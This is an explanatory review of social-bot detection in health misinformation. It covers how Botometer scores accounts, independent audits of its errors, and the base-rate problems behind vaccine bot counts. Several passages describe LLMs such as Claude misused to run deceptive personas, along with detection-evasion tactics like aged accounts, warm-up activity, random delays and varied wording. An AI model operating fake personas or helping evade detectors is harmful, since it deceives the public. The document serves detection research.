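# Detecting accounts run by language models in health misinformation campaigns

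## How bot detectors work and what language models change

A social bot is a social media account whose posts or actions come wholly or largely from software. Many are harmless, such as @big_ben_clock, a Twitter account that only tweets every hour (Yang, Varol and colleagues, *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots*, 2019). Others pose as people, and researchers have reported them in online arguments about vaccines, COVID-19 and cannabis. To find bots in bulk, researchers commonly use supervised detectors, which learn from accounts already labelled "bot" or "human" and then score new accounts by their resemblance to those. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, complicate detection because they write fluent text in almost any voice, and clumsy text was one of the clues the detectors relied on.

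### Four accounts, one false claim

Suppose four accounts post on the same afternoon that the measles vaccine makes girls infertile. A script runs the first account and pulls the sentence from a list. An LLM runs the second, writing as a worried mother in Ohio and answering the people who reply. A man in an office runs the third, also posing as a mother in Ohio but typing every word himself. The fourth belongs to an actual mother in Ohio who believes the claim.

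The posts may look identical, but identifying each kind of account takes different evidence. An investigator can show that the scripted account is automated from its activity record, since it posts at fixed intervals, repeats the same sentence, and takes no break for sleep. These patterns don't establish that an account is LLM-operated, meaning that an LLM writes the posts, chooses the actions, or both, because an ordinary script produces the same patterns. Machine-written text doesn't establish it either, because the real mother might have asked a chatbot to tidy up her post. The company that supplies the model often has better evidence. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, explains in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that it may observe an influence operation while the operators are still building it, whereas a social media site usually first sees the operation once its content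 is circulating.

An account that a person runs from an office is classified by who controls it and who pays that person. Researchers often call such accounts trolls, though usage varies. *A Call for a Public Health Agenda for Social Media Research* applies the word to any human-run account that aims to disrupt, paid or unpaid, while *How Twitter data sampling biases U.S. voter behavior characterizations* reserves it for fake accounts controlled by state-sponsored agencies. *A New Application of Social Impact in Social Media* describes a vaccine study in which trolls posted both pro- and anti-vaccination messages under #VaccinateUS. The researchers identified those accounts from lists that US authorities had compiled.

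Nothing about the real mother's account is evidence of deception, and a perfect bot detector would not flag her or any other real person. Only medical evidence is relevant to her post, and it can show no more than that the claim is false. People like her may also be the most common source of health misinformation. *A Call for a Public Health Agenda* cites a review of 57 studies in which people with no institutional affiliation appeared to be the most frequent source.

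A health misinformation campaign is an organised effort to spread false or misleading health claims. It could use scripts, LLMs and office staff together, and it could also boost a real mother's post without her knowledge. To show that a campaign exists, an investigator needs evidence of organisation, because evidence of automation is not enough. Showing that the posts change what readers believe would take separate evidence.

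Many real accounts fall between these types. Botometer, the most widely used detector, let visitors to its website label the accounts they had looked up. Elmas (2026) counted 5,710 responses in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, of which 897 were for "cyborg", the usual word for an account that a person and a program share.

### From account to score

Indiana University opened Botometer to the public in May 2014, at first under the name BotOrNot. It works only on Twitter (now X). According to *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), the system takes each account's 200 most recent tweets, plus tweets that mention the account, and reduces them to more than 1,000 numbers, known as features. These cover the user profile, friends, network, timing, language and sentiment. Some are simple, such as the length of the screen name or the number of adjectives. Version 3 added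 features that compare an account's recent posting rate with its long-term average, because an account that averages one tweet a day over five years but has posted 500 a day for the last two days has probably been deleting tweets in bulk.

The program then needs examples, so the developers assembled datasets of labeled accounts. The labels serve as ground truth, meaning that the program treats them as correct, but they vary in quality. People judged some accounts by eye. Other datasets consist of fake followers that the researchers bought, celebrities whom the developers counted as human, or bots that researchers caught with decoy accounts posting gibberish. The tutorial acknowledges that there is no agreed operational definition of a social bot and that even experienced researchers cannot classify some accounts. Labels also become outdated. For *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles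 of Specialized Classifiers* (2020), Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues inspected 50 accounts that were labeled human but received high bot scores from their new model. Most no longer fit the label because they had been silent for years, had turned to spam, or were controlled by third-party applications.

The training procedure uses the labelled accounts to build a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests on features (is the account younger than 90 days? does it follow fifty times as many accounts as it has followers?), and training selects tests that separate the labelled bots from the labelled humans. A new account goes through every tree. If 83 trees out of 100 end in "bot", the raw score is 0.83.

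A score of 0.83 means that the account resembles the training bots more than an account with a score of 0.6 does, not that it has an 83% chance of being a bot. Researchers who want a count have to choose a threshold, most often 0.5, and their choice can change the result. In the 2022 tutorial's comparison of tweets about two cryptocurrencies and about Apple stock, likely bots posted a larger share of the cryptocurrency tweets at a threshold of 0.5, but a larger share of the Apple tweets at 0.7.

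Successive versions changed both the examples and the method:

| Version | Launch | Training data | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | May 2014 | One dataset, with bots lured by decoy accounts | 1,150 features |
| v2 | May 2016 | Adds accounts labelled by hand | Same number of features |
| v3 | May 2018 | Seven datasets, including spam bots, bought followers and celebrities | 1,209 features; rescaled scores; an estimated probability of automation |
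| v4 | 2020 | Fourteen datasets | A separate classifier for each type of bot |
| BotometerLite | 2020 | Five datasets, chosen from eight | Profile data only, for speed |

Version 4 is the largest redesign. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues had found that different bots stand out on different features: old-style spambots on their use of adjectives, political spambots on sentiment, fake followers on the ratio of accounts followed to followers. A single forest trained on one type therefore missed others. Their answer was to train one forest $RF_0$ on everything, as a detector of humans, and a specialist forest $RF_i$ for each bot type. If $s_0$ and $s_i$ are the raw scores, the system compares

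$$s'_0 = 1 - s_0, \qquad s'_i = s_i \ \text{ for } i \geq 1$$

and lets the largest value win. Say the general forest returns 0.3, which counts as 0.7 for "human", the spam specialist returns 0.2 and the fake-follower specialist 0.9. The fake-follower verdict wins, and the system calibrates that 0.9 into the final score. On six test datasets, two of which overlapped with the training data, the redesign raised the average share of bots caught from 42% to 84%. It still has no specialist for a type of bot that nobody has labelled, and labelled LLM-operated accounts are hard to come by for the reason given above.

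Scores from different versions of Botometer are usually not comparable, so two studies of the same vaccine debate a few years apart can disagree only because the tool changed. Use of the live service fell to zero in July 2023, after Twitter restricted access to its data. Botometer X replaced it in September 2024. The new version returns archived scores, or new ones if users supply their own data, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* catalogue entry.

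### Measures of accuracy

Testing a detector on a set of labelled accounts gives four counts: bots flagged (true positives, TP), bots missed (false negatives, FN), humans not flagged (true negatives, TN) and humans flagged (false positives, FP). Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of bots that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of humans that it does not flag, and precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots.

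$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{TN}{TN+FP} \qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

The base rate $\pi$ is the true share of bots among the accounts under examination, $(TP+FN)$ divided by the total. Precision depends on it heavily:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

If 1,500 of 10,000 accounts are bots, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 1,350 bots and 850 humans, for a precision of 61%. If only 200 are bots, it flags 180 bots and 980 humans, and precision drops to 16%. A researcher who counted every flagged account in the second sample as a bot would report 11.6% bots when the true share is 2%.

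AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the detector scores a random bot above a random human:

$$\text{AUC}=P(S_{\text{bot}}>S_{\text{human}})$$

with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Neither the threshold nor the base rate enters into it, so an excellent AUC can go with poor precision. Botometer's version 4 reached 0.99 in cross-validation, a procedure in which the developers train on part of the labelled data and test on the rest. That figure holds for accounts that resemble the labelled ones. Where the accounts in a study differ from the training accounts, a situation known as distribution shift, accuracy can fall, and independent audits have found large errors.

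Botometer's developers knew about the base-rate problem and in version 3 added a Complete Automation Probability, which applies Bayes' theorem to the score $S$:

$$P(\text{Bot}\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid \text{Bot})\,P(\text{Bot})}{P(S)}$$

They set $P(\text{Bot})$ to 0.15, based on an earlier estimate that 9–15% of active Twitter accounts were bots in 2017. Yang and colleagues said in 2019 that a sample of suspicious accounts would call for a higher figure. By the same logic, a quiet patients' group calls for a lower one, and a health researcher who uses the detector's probability unadjusted is assuming 15%. The 2022 tutorial describes a threshold at which 10% of flagged accounts are human and calls this a false positive rate of 10%, but that figure is one minus precision. The false positive rate is the share of human accounts that are flagged, or one minus specificity. The two can differ widely.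 In the sample with 200 bots above, the false positive rate is 10%, while 84% of the flagged accounts are human.

### Four families of signal

Bot detectors use four kinds of signals. Content signals come from an account's text, images and profile description. Account-history signals come from records that build up slowly, such as account age, follower counts and total posts. Behavioural signals come from the order, timing and type of an account's actions. Network signals come from which other accounts it follows, shares content from or resembles.

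LLMs have weakened content signals the most. Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, draws on Emilio Ferrara's argument that awkward syntax and repetition came from bot operators' templates rather than from automation itself. LLMs can now produce fluent posts and invented biographies at almost no cost, and image generators supply the faces. Some operators are still careless, so *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) overstates the change when it calls detection from grammar errors or simple repetition obsolete. One network in Anthropic's 2026 report used Claude to rewrite news for about 70 fake sites, which published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. A sudden change in an account's writing style can also still suggest that the account has changed hands or been automated.

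Operators can fill in any profile field as they like, but even with an LLM they cannot edit the platform's record of when an account opened or what it has done since. Katyal's analysis relies on this difference. On 2,432 labelled Twitter accounts, a classifier using only account-history features reached an AUC of 0.977, against 0.830 for one using only content features. The gap probably overstates the value of account history. About 46% of the human accounts in that dataset were verified, against 1% of the bots, whereas Elmas found that 0.35% of a large background sample of Twitter accounts were verified. Bots are easier to tell from prominent people than from ordinary patients and parents with a few dozen followers. Katyal's dataset also contains no bots run by an LLM. Operators can get around account-history checks by buying aged accounts or by "warming up" new ones with innocuous activity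 before use. An LLM makes it easy to produce months of such activity, but operators still have to wait for new accounts to age.

Researchers disagree about whether behavioural signals, such as regular posting patterns, still distinguish LLM-driven bots from people. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a detector that writes out an account's actions as a sequence and compresses it like a computer file. A repeating loop of post, share, share shrinks to almost nothing, while a person's more erratic sequence does not. The method depends on LLM-driven bots still being more regular than people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, expect the opposite, with posting rhythms that differ from one fake persona to the next, though theirs is a policy paper and the claim is largely a forecast. Operators could easily add random delays long before LLMs. LLMs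 also let them make each action fit its context, for example by replying to a post that is actually on the subject. High volume remains hard to disguise, because an account as active as fifty people stands out, and an operator who spreads the activity over fifty accounts has to hide the links between them.

Those links are the network signals. Yang and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that each account in a botnet can look genuine on its own and stand out only when compared with the others. Detection methods therefore look for similarities that independent people would be unlikely to produce. Comparing accounts this way is laborious, since 10,000 accounts make about 50 million pairs. LLMs weaken the method by giving every account its own wording, slang and interests. Schroeder and colleagues add that such accounts could infiltrate a community and gain human followers there. But the accounts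 still serve one purpose and someone has to set them up, so they can still have traits in common. Most of the more than 250 commenting accounts that amplified the 70 fake news sites were created in the same two months.

### Writing posts and operating accounts

How many of these signals an LLM affects depends on what the operator uses it for. Often the LLM only writes the posts, so only their content changes. For example, an operator might ask it for two hundred posts against a vaccine, each in the voice of a different parent, and then have a scheduling program publish them or a person paste them in by hand. A scheduler that posts every forty minutes produces the same mechanical timing as before. But when a person pastes the posts, the timing is human, and a behavioural detector has nothing to find even though an LLM wrote every word.

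In the other arrangement, the LLM also chooses what the account does. A program gives it a description of the persona and a post from the feed, the LLM returns "like", "share", "ignore" or the text of a reply, and the program carries that out. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with older bots, which followed scripts and fixed rules. The LLM's choice depends on the post's content, so the LLM also shapes the account's behaviour and, over time, its network position. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) documents a commercial political operation that used Claude in this way for more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook. The surrounding program is still ordinary software that determines how often it calls the LLM and how many accounts run from one server, so regularities can persist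 there whatever the LLM writes.

Anthropic tests how well its models can plan and run a whole campaign, a larger task than operating an account, using versions trained to comply with every request. In July 2026 it reported that such a version of Claude Opus 5 was still well below what an autonomous operation would need. In September the equivalent version of Claude Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. That test was simulated, and Anthropic thought the model had probably reached the limit of what it could measure.

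## Audits of Botometer and similar detectors

Auditors have tested Botometer independently of its developers by running it on accounts they could identify as bots or humans by other means, and by inspecting accounts it flagged in published studies. They found error rates high enough to overturn some of those studies' bot counts. The errors come from wrong or unrepresentative training labels, from accounts unlike those in the training data, and from the score thresholds used to classify accounts as bots.

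### Three months of daily scores

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, followed 4,134 Twitter accounts from five datasets. Two datasets contained the official accounts of politicians, 516 from the German parliament and 502 from the US Congress. Two contained bots, 928 that mostly tweet in English (many from Botwiki, an online catalogue of creative bots) and 27 that tweet in German. The last dataset, with 699 bots and 1,462 humans, came from Botometer's developers, who had used it to train the tool.

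The auditors deliberately chose accounts that were easy to classify. Most of the bots from outside the developers' dataset say in their profiles that they are bots, and members of Congress are clearly people. The auditors reasoned that a detector that confuses the two will do worse on messier real data. This argument is weaker for the bots than for the humans, because the version of Botometer they tested, version 3, had learned largely from spam bots and bought followers, and a bot that tweets generated art resembles neither.

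A script requested a Botometer score for every account at midnight each day from 3 March to 2 June 2019, producing 374,724 valid scores. Using each account's average, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser calculated an AUC of 0.85 for the five datasets together, compared with the 0.94 the developers had published. The AUC was 0.93 for separating the mostly English-language bots from US politicians, but only 0.77 for separating them from German politicians. These figures use the language-independent score, which the developers provide for accounts that don't tweet in English. With the English score, the AUC for German politicians against German bots dropped from 0.76 to 0.68.

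Botometer's results for members of Congress may overstate its accuracy. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, report that Botometer flagged 47% of members at a threshold of 0.5 in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019. They suspect that the developers had meanwhile added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans.

To account for the base rate, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also resampled the accounts into populations of 100,000 with 15% bots, the developers' assumption for Twitter. They used a strict threshold of 0.76, taken from a study of German party followers. Of the accounts above it, 59% were bots and 41% were humans, and about 80% of the bots scored below it. When the human accounts belonged to German politicians, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and about 90% of the bots scored below the threshold. Another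 study had used a threshold of 0.25 on the Complete Automation Probability. With that threshold, 55% of the flagged accounts were bots and 29% of the bots were flagged. With the German politicians, these figures fell to 30% and 18%.

Botometer's precision of 59% and sensitivity of 20% imply a specificity of about 97.5%, using the precision formula. It therefore correctly cleared about 39 of every 40 humans, but about two in five of the accounts it flagged were human.

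Scores for the same account also changed over time. The table shows the share of accounts in each group that scored both above and below the threshold during the three months.

| Accounts | Score threshold of 0.76 | Automation probability threshold of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| New bots, mostly English | 27.2% | 37.5% |
| German bots | 22.2% | 33.3% |
| Bots in the developers' dataset | 13.9% | 17.7% |
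| German politicians | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| Humans in the developers' dataset | 3.1% | 4.7% |
| US politicians | 0.6% | 1% |

Botometer scores change over time because they depend on an account's latest tweets and mentions. A researcher who scores accounts on a single day can therefore classify an account as a bot that would have passed as human on another day. In their 2022 tutorial, Yang and colleagues, who include two of Botometer's creators, show one account's score fluctuating for more than a year and advise researchers to run the analysis right after collecting the posts. That keeps the score relevant to the posts under study, but it doesn't show which day's classification was right. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend repeating the scoring over time.

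Botometer's developers objected to the German results. In 2020, Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues suggested that some of the politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians who had scored above 0.76 and found one such case, a member who had linked her Facebook page to Twitter so that her posts appeared on both. Most of the others had hardly tweeted during the period. Yang and colleagues accept that Botometer sometimes performs poorly on inactive accounts because it has too little data. The developers also added bots and politicians from the audit to the training data for version 4, which was sensible but means those accounts can't be used to test that version independently.

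### Inspecting the flagged accounts

Politicians and self-declared bots are not typical Twitter users, so Gallwitz and Kreil instead examined accounts that published studies had counted as bots. Most research teams would not share their lists. One team that did, Dunn and colleagues, had scored about 5.1 million accounts that tweeted about vaccines between 2017 and 2019 and counted 197,971 of them, just under 4%, as bots.

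Gallwitz and Kreil sorted that list by user ID and took every 1,500th account, for a sample of 132. Eleven no longer existed. For the other 121, they read the tweets and replies, looked for odd timing, checked which apps had sent the posts, and tried to identify the owners. They judged 116 to be people or organisations with no sign of automation. These included a paediatrician in California, a trauma surgeon at a veterans' hospital and a former director at the World Health Organization. At least two had entered the study by retweeting an appeal that mentioned vaccinations and sought a blood donor for a dog. The remaining five accounts used some automation, such as a feed of research jobs, but none was involved in spreading vaccine-critical claims.

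Gallwitz and Kreil also repeated Keller and Klinger's study of the followers of German political parties, which had put the share of bots at 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. Using the same threshold of 0.76 in May 2019, they got 51.8%. A fivefold rise in bots was hard to believe, and a sample of 109 flagged accounts contained none. More than a fifth of the 109 had tweeted exactly once, and Gallwitz and Kreil found that a single tweet gave any new account a score near the maximum. Others had been silent for months or years, or had posted their progress from a mobile game.

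Many health researchers delete flagged accounts before they analyse what people think about a vaccine or a treatment. If the detector mistakes quiet accounts for bots, the bot count is wrong and the analysis also leaves out people who rarely post.

Gallwitz and Kreil's conclusion that nearly all the flagged vaccine accounts were human is hard to dispute, and the evidence for it is much better than for their other conclusion. Two other teams had similar results when they checked Botometer's output in COVID-19 studies. One found no bots among 500 users, 29 of whom Botometer had flagged. The other found that one of 68 flagged accounts was automated.

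Gallwitz and Kreil also write that they have yet to see a credible example of a malicious social bot. Finding none among 121 accounts is compatible with a true bot rate of up to about 2.5%, or nearly 5,000 accounts on the full list. Some of the 11 deleted accounts may have been bots that Twitter had caught, and inspection by eye misses bots that pass for human. Their claim is also hard to reconcile with the operation that Anthropic documented in 2025, in which Claude ran more than 100 political personas.

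In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues accuse some critics, whom they do not name, of cherry-picking small groups of accounts with high error rates and then declaring that no detector works or that social bots do not exist. The accusation is partly justified for another of Gallwitz and Kreil's tests, in which they ran Botometer on groups of known people and reported that it flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. Readers cannot tell whether it would have made fewer errors on other groups. There is little basis for the accusation when a sample is taken at fixed intervals from a study's complete list of bots. Yang and colleagues also ask critics to publish hand-labelled accounts so that developers can train detectors on them, which Gallwitz and Kreil did, adding a comment on each account.

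### Wrong labels and lopsided samples

Some of these errors come from the training labels. The largest group of "bots" in Botometer's 2019 training collection consists of spammy or promotional accounts from 2009 and 2010. According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the researchers who collected these accounts called them "content polluters" and never claimed they were automated. Other accounts were labelled bots because they seemed to have joined "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to build an audience. A detector trained on such labels learns to flag behaviour that humans engage in.

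Hand-labelling introduces its own bias, because people are more likely to call an account a bot when they disagree with it. This is a serious risk for vaccine datasets, since annotators who support vaccination might label sincere opponents as bots.

Newer datasets can have the same problem. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025), the labels in TwiBot-22, a benchmark of about a million accounts, combine hand-crafted rules with the output of seven existing classifiers. These labels were reportedly 10.5% more accurate than those of the previous version, but a new detector's score on TwiBot-22 still partly measures its agreement with older detectors.

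Even when the labels are correct, a detector can also learn to rely on features that have little to do with whether an account is a bot. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) re-examined the public datasets on which complex detectors often score almost perfectly. On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used, they reached 98% accuracy by classifying an account as human if it had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" and as a bot otherwise. This was only two points below the best detector, a deep neural network. Checking only whether an account had liked more than 16 tweets also gave 98%.

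The earthquake rule works because of where the humans came from. The dataset's creators had reused accounts from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to people who tweeted about an earthquake and asked them for details. Other datasets have quirks of their own:

- In twibot-2020, the question of whether Twitter has verified the account gives 82% accuracy, five points below the best published detector. The creators had started from well-known verified users and labelled every verified account human.
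- In caverlee-2011, two questions give 91%, and one of them is whether the account opened after 27 November 2009. The collectors began trapping spammers that December, and few of the spammers they caught had accounts more than a month older than that.

Decision trees with at most four levels of questions came within five percentage points of the best published accuracy on most of the datasets. But Hays and colleagues found that a detector trained on one dataset usually doesn't work on another, so this accuracy doesn't show that bots are easy to spot. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing gives 0.5. A random forest trained on twibot-2020 scored 0.72 on unseen accounts from the same dataset and between 0.49 and 0.56 on nine others. They also trained forests on all the datasets but one and tested them on the one left out. These forests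 scored between 0.52 and 0.62 on seven of the ten datasets. The three datasets with better results shared accounts with others or had creators who used similar methods.

These forests used at most four features, all simple counts such as followers and tweets, so the results do not measure how well Botometer itself transfers. They are still relevant to version 4's specialist classifiers, which can work only if spam bots in one dataset resemble those in another. Hays and colleagues found that a small decision tree could identify which of seven datasets a spam bot came from with 97% accuracy. In one dataset the spammers had liked several tweets, and in another they wrote in Italian. A specialist spam classifier trained on such data may learn traits specific to those datasets rather than traits of spam bots in general.

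### Unfamiliar bots and later years

Distribution shift causes errors even when every label is correct. Katyal credits Cresci and colleagues with first demonstrating this in 2017, when earlier classifiers performed much worse on "social spambots" designed to look human.

Torusdağ, Kutlu and Selçuk (2022), in *Evaluation of social bot detection models*, compared four detectors using 20 public datasets. One, by Kudugunta and Ferrara, uses ten profile features. Its accuracy was 98–99% on data of the kind used in the original studies, but ranged from 24% to 88% on six combinations of datasets it was not trained on. Accuracy can fall far below 50% when features that indicated bots in the training data, such as high activity, indicate humans in the test data. The accuracy of a second detector, by Efthimion and colleagues, fell from 92–96% to 56–83%.

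Botometer came out best of the four, but Torusdağ and colleagues took its results from the developers' own papers, because it could score only live accounts and Twitter had removed many of those in the datasets. In those papers, the AUC of version 3 ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, depending on the pair of datasets used for training and testing. The score of 1.00 came from a pair in which the human accounts in both datasets were verified accounts. Version 4, when trained only on cresci-2017, caught 98% of the bots in other accounts from that dataset, but only 34% of the bots among accounts that Botometer's users had reported as misclassified, a set that is difficult by construction.

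A stricter test leaves one whole botnet out of the training data and then checks whether the detector can find it. Reubold, Escher and colleagues (2022), in *How to Protect the Public Opinion Against New Types of Bots?*, ran this test with 20 sets of bots. They could not retrain Botometer, so they took published results from 2018 and sorted them by whether its training data had included each type. Its average accuracy was 70% on the familiar types and 36% on the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy varied widely between groups. It was 83% for accounts that had attacked the journalist Brian Krebs, 3% for a botnet that lured users to dubious websites, and exactly zero for a group of bots with more than nine million followers. The zero suggests that the Botometer figures count only bots, which would make them sensitivities (the share of bots detected) rather than accuracies.

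Reubold and colleagues also built their own detector, which ignores details such as username length and relies on what accounts do and write. It averaged 89% on the botnets left out of training, so better features can reduce the damage from distribution shift. But half the accounts in each test were bots. If the detector kept the same average error rates in a population with 5% bots, its precision would drop from about 90% to about 33%.

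It is harder to establish how quickly a detector loses accuracy. In *Detecção de Bots Sociais*, da Mata, Dias and Salles trained three common types of model on accounts from one period and tested them on accounts from later ones, using data from 2010 to 2018 and a refresh in 2021. Taking 75% accuracy as the minimum, they concluded that a detector was useful for no more than four years. The models still recognised humans but missed more and more of the bots.

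The figure of four years is rough. A neural network trained on varied 2016 data still scored above 75% in 2021. Some models trained on 2014 data failed on the 2016 bots but recovered on the 2018 bots, which ageing alone would not produce. The 2014 bots were bought followers, the 2016 bots were mostly spammers, and the 2018 bots came from a dataset on the US midterm elections, so the experiment mixes the effects of time and bot type. The distinction may not matter much to someone who wants to use an old detector today, because time has passed and the types of bot have also changed.

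### Scores used as verdicts

A detector with good labels and familiar accounts can still give a misleading count if researchers choose the threshold badly. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that the usual method is circular. Let $x$ be an account's features. The classifier that makes the fewest errors calls the account a bot only if

$$P(\text{Bot})\,p(x\mid \text{Bot}) > \bigl(1-P(\text{Bot})\bigr)\,p(x\mid \text{Human})$$

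The rule requires $P(\text{Bot})$, the share of bots in the population, which is what the study is meant to measure. Lowering the threshold amounts to assuming a larger share, so researchers who expect many bots will choose a low threshold and find many. Among the German party followers, lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.5 raised the apparent share of bots from 51.8% to 67%.

Botometer's developers warned on their website against picking an arbitrary cut-off and treating every account above it as a bot. In version 3, they changed the displayed range from 0 to 1 to 0 to 5 to discourage people from reading scores as probabilities. For studies that need a cut-off, Yang and colleagues recommend labelling a batch of the study's own accounts by hand, first to check whether Botometer works on them and then to choose the threshold. They advise researchers who cannot do that to at least repeat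 the analysis at several thresholds. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser also recommend checking every flagged account by hand, or a random sample if that is not possible, and publishing the account IDs.

The two research teams disagree about what to do without a threshold. Yang and colleagues prefer to compare whole distributions of scores, for instance between accounts discussing a topic and a suitable baseline group. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against using distributions to judge how common bots are, because in their data, populations with the same share of bots had differently shaped distributions, and so did groups made up entirely of humans. Their objection is strong for health topics. If people who discuss a rare disease tweet less often than the baseline group, the two groups' scores may differ even if neither contains a bot.

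Hand-checking offers a way out of the circularity, because it can supply the detector's sensitivity and specificity in the population under study. If $f$ is the share of accounts flagged, the base rate follows from the definitions:

$$\pi=\frac{f+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Bot counts depend heavily on a detector's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose that 100,000 accounts discuss a vaccine and 5% of them are bots. A detector with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 4,000 of the 5,000 bots and 9,500 of the 95,000 humans. Its precision is 4,000 out of 13,500, or about 30%. A researcher who counts every flagged account as a bot would report 13.5% bots. Correcting for sensitivity and specificity gives $(0.135-0.1)/0.7$, the true 5%. Raising precision to 90% at the same sensitivity would require a specificity of about 99.5%.

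Now suppose that the operators switch to LLMs and the bots become fluent enough to halve the detector's sensitivity, from 80% to 40%. The detector flags 2,000 bots and the same 9,500 humans, so precision falls to about 17%. The share of accounts flagged also falls, from 13.5% to 11.5%, although the number of bots has not changed. A researcher who corrects for the detector's errors using the old sensitivity would estimate that only about 2% of accounts are bots, so bots would seem to have become less common.

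To notice the change, the researcher would also have to check unflagged accounts. In this example, 3,000 of the 88,500 unflagged accounts are bots, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 17, though the person checking would have to be able to recognise them.

Recent evidence on that last condition is discouraging. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) compares groups of people with automatic detectors on 305 accounts of known type. The people had the highest overall accuracy, 64.5%, and the highest precision, 67%, which means that about one in three accounts they flagged as bots was not a bot. The detectors generally caught more of the bots. Repeating the 2019 audit on Botometer is no longer practical because it required fresh scores every day and the live service has ended.

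## Counts of bots in health conversations

Most studies of bots in health debates concern vaccines and Twitter. In 2018 Broniatowski and colleagues reported that bots and trolls were amplifying the vaccine debate. In 2020 Dunn and colleagues reported that bots had only a limited role in it. Both findings can be right, because Broniatowski's team measured what accounts posted, while Dunn's team measured what ordinary users could have seen.

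### Posts sent and posts seen

Broniatowski and colleagues examined 1,793,690 tweets from July 2014 to September 2017. They looked at known and suspected bots and trolls, using a strict Botometer threshold of 4 on a five-point scale. According to *Weaponized Health Communication*, the Communication Initiative's summary of the paper, Russian trolls, sophisticated bots and "content polluters" (accounts that spread malware and unsolicited content) all tweeted about vaccination at higher rates than average users. Content polluters shared anti-vaccine messages 75% more than average. The Russian trolls posted on both sides of the debate, with 43% of the #VaccinateUS messages favouring vaccination, 38% opposing it and 19% neutral.

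Accounts that post at a higher rate can still produce a small share of the conversation. If content polluters make up 1% of accounts and post, on average, 75% more anti-vaccine messages per account than other users, they produce less than 2% of those messages.

The evidence is also better for the trolls than for the bots. The researchers tied the #VaccinateUS accounts to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian state-backed company, so Botometer's errors don't affect that result. "Content polluter" is a label for spammers, and it doesn't show that an account is automated. The accounts that Broniatowski's team could not identify were more polarised and more anti-vaccine than average.

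Dunn and colleagues measured users' potential exposure to vaccine tweets. They sampled 53,188 active Twitter users in the United States, recorded whom these users followed and retweeted, and matched these records to about 21 million vaccine-related tweets from January 2017 to December 2019. A tweet counted as a potential exposure if it came from an account the user followed. The median number of potential exposures per user was 757 for all vaccine tweets, 27 for vaccine-critical tweets, and zero for vaccine tweets from bots. The 75th percentile for bot tweets was 12.

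Retweets followed a similar pattern. Of all users, 36.7% had retweeted something about vaccines, 4.5% had retweeted vaccine-critical content, and 2.1% had retweeted a bot. Among the 5.8% of users whose potential exposures were mostly vaccine-critical, 8.8% had retweeted a bot. By these figures, this group made up roughly a quarter of all users who had retweeted bots.

Follower counts explain much of the gap between posting and exposure. Dunn wrote in The Conversation's *Do Twitter bots spread vaccine misinformation* that a tweet from an account with no followers is not equivalent to a major news article or a doctor's advice. Pierri, DeVerna and colleagues (2023) reported in *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* that Robert F. Kennedy Jr, who led an anti-vaccine organisation, had 416,200 followers in April 2022. A bot with 20 followers would have to tweet 20,810 times to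 create as many potential exposures as one tweet from Kennedy, so a count of posts would greatly overstate the bot's relative reach.

Botometer's false positives strengthen Dunn's conclusion. Gallwitz and Kreil hand-checked a sample of the accounts that Dunn's team had counted as bots and judged nearly all of them to be human, so even the small exposure attributed to bots was probably exposure to people. Missed bots are a more serious concern. For users at the 75th percentile, bots accounted for 0.5% of vaccine exposures. If Botometer had detected only one bot in five, and the missed bots were as visible as the others, that share would rise to 2.5%. But bots that pass for human may also attract more followers, in which case 2.5% would be too low.

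Potential exposure is an imperfect measure too. Users don't read everything the accounts they follow post, and they see tweets from other accounts through searches and recommendations. The measure also misses some of the ways bots amplify content. If a thousand bots like a real person's tweet and Twitter's ranking then shows it to more people, those views don't count as exposure to bots. Dunn's results are good evidence that few users received vaccine content directly from bots, but they leave this indirect route largely untested.

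### Counts from the pandemic

COVID-19 brought many more studies, and most of them went back to counting accounts. Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Social Bots' Involvement in the COVID-19 Vaccine Discussions on Twitter*, collected tweets with hashtags for four vaccine makers from December 2020 to August 2021. They ran 102,844 accounts through Botometer and classified the 9,122 (8.87%) that scored above 0.5 as bots. These accounts had posted 11% of the tweets.

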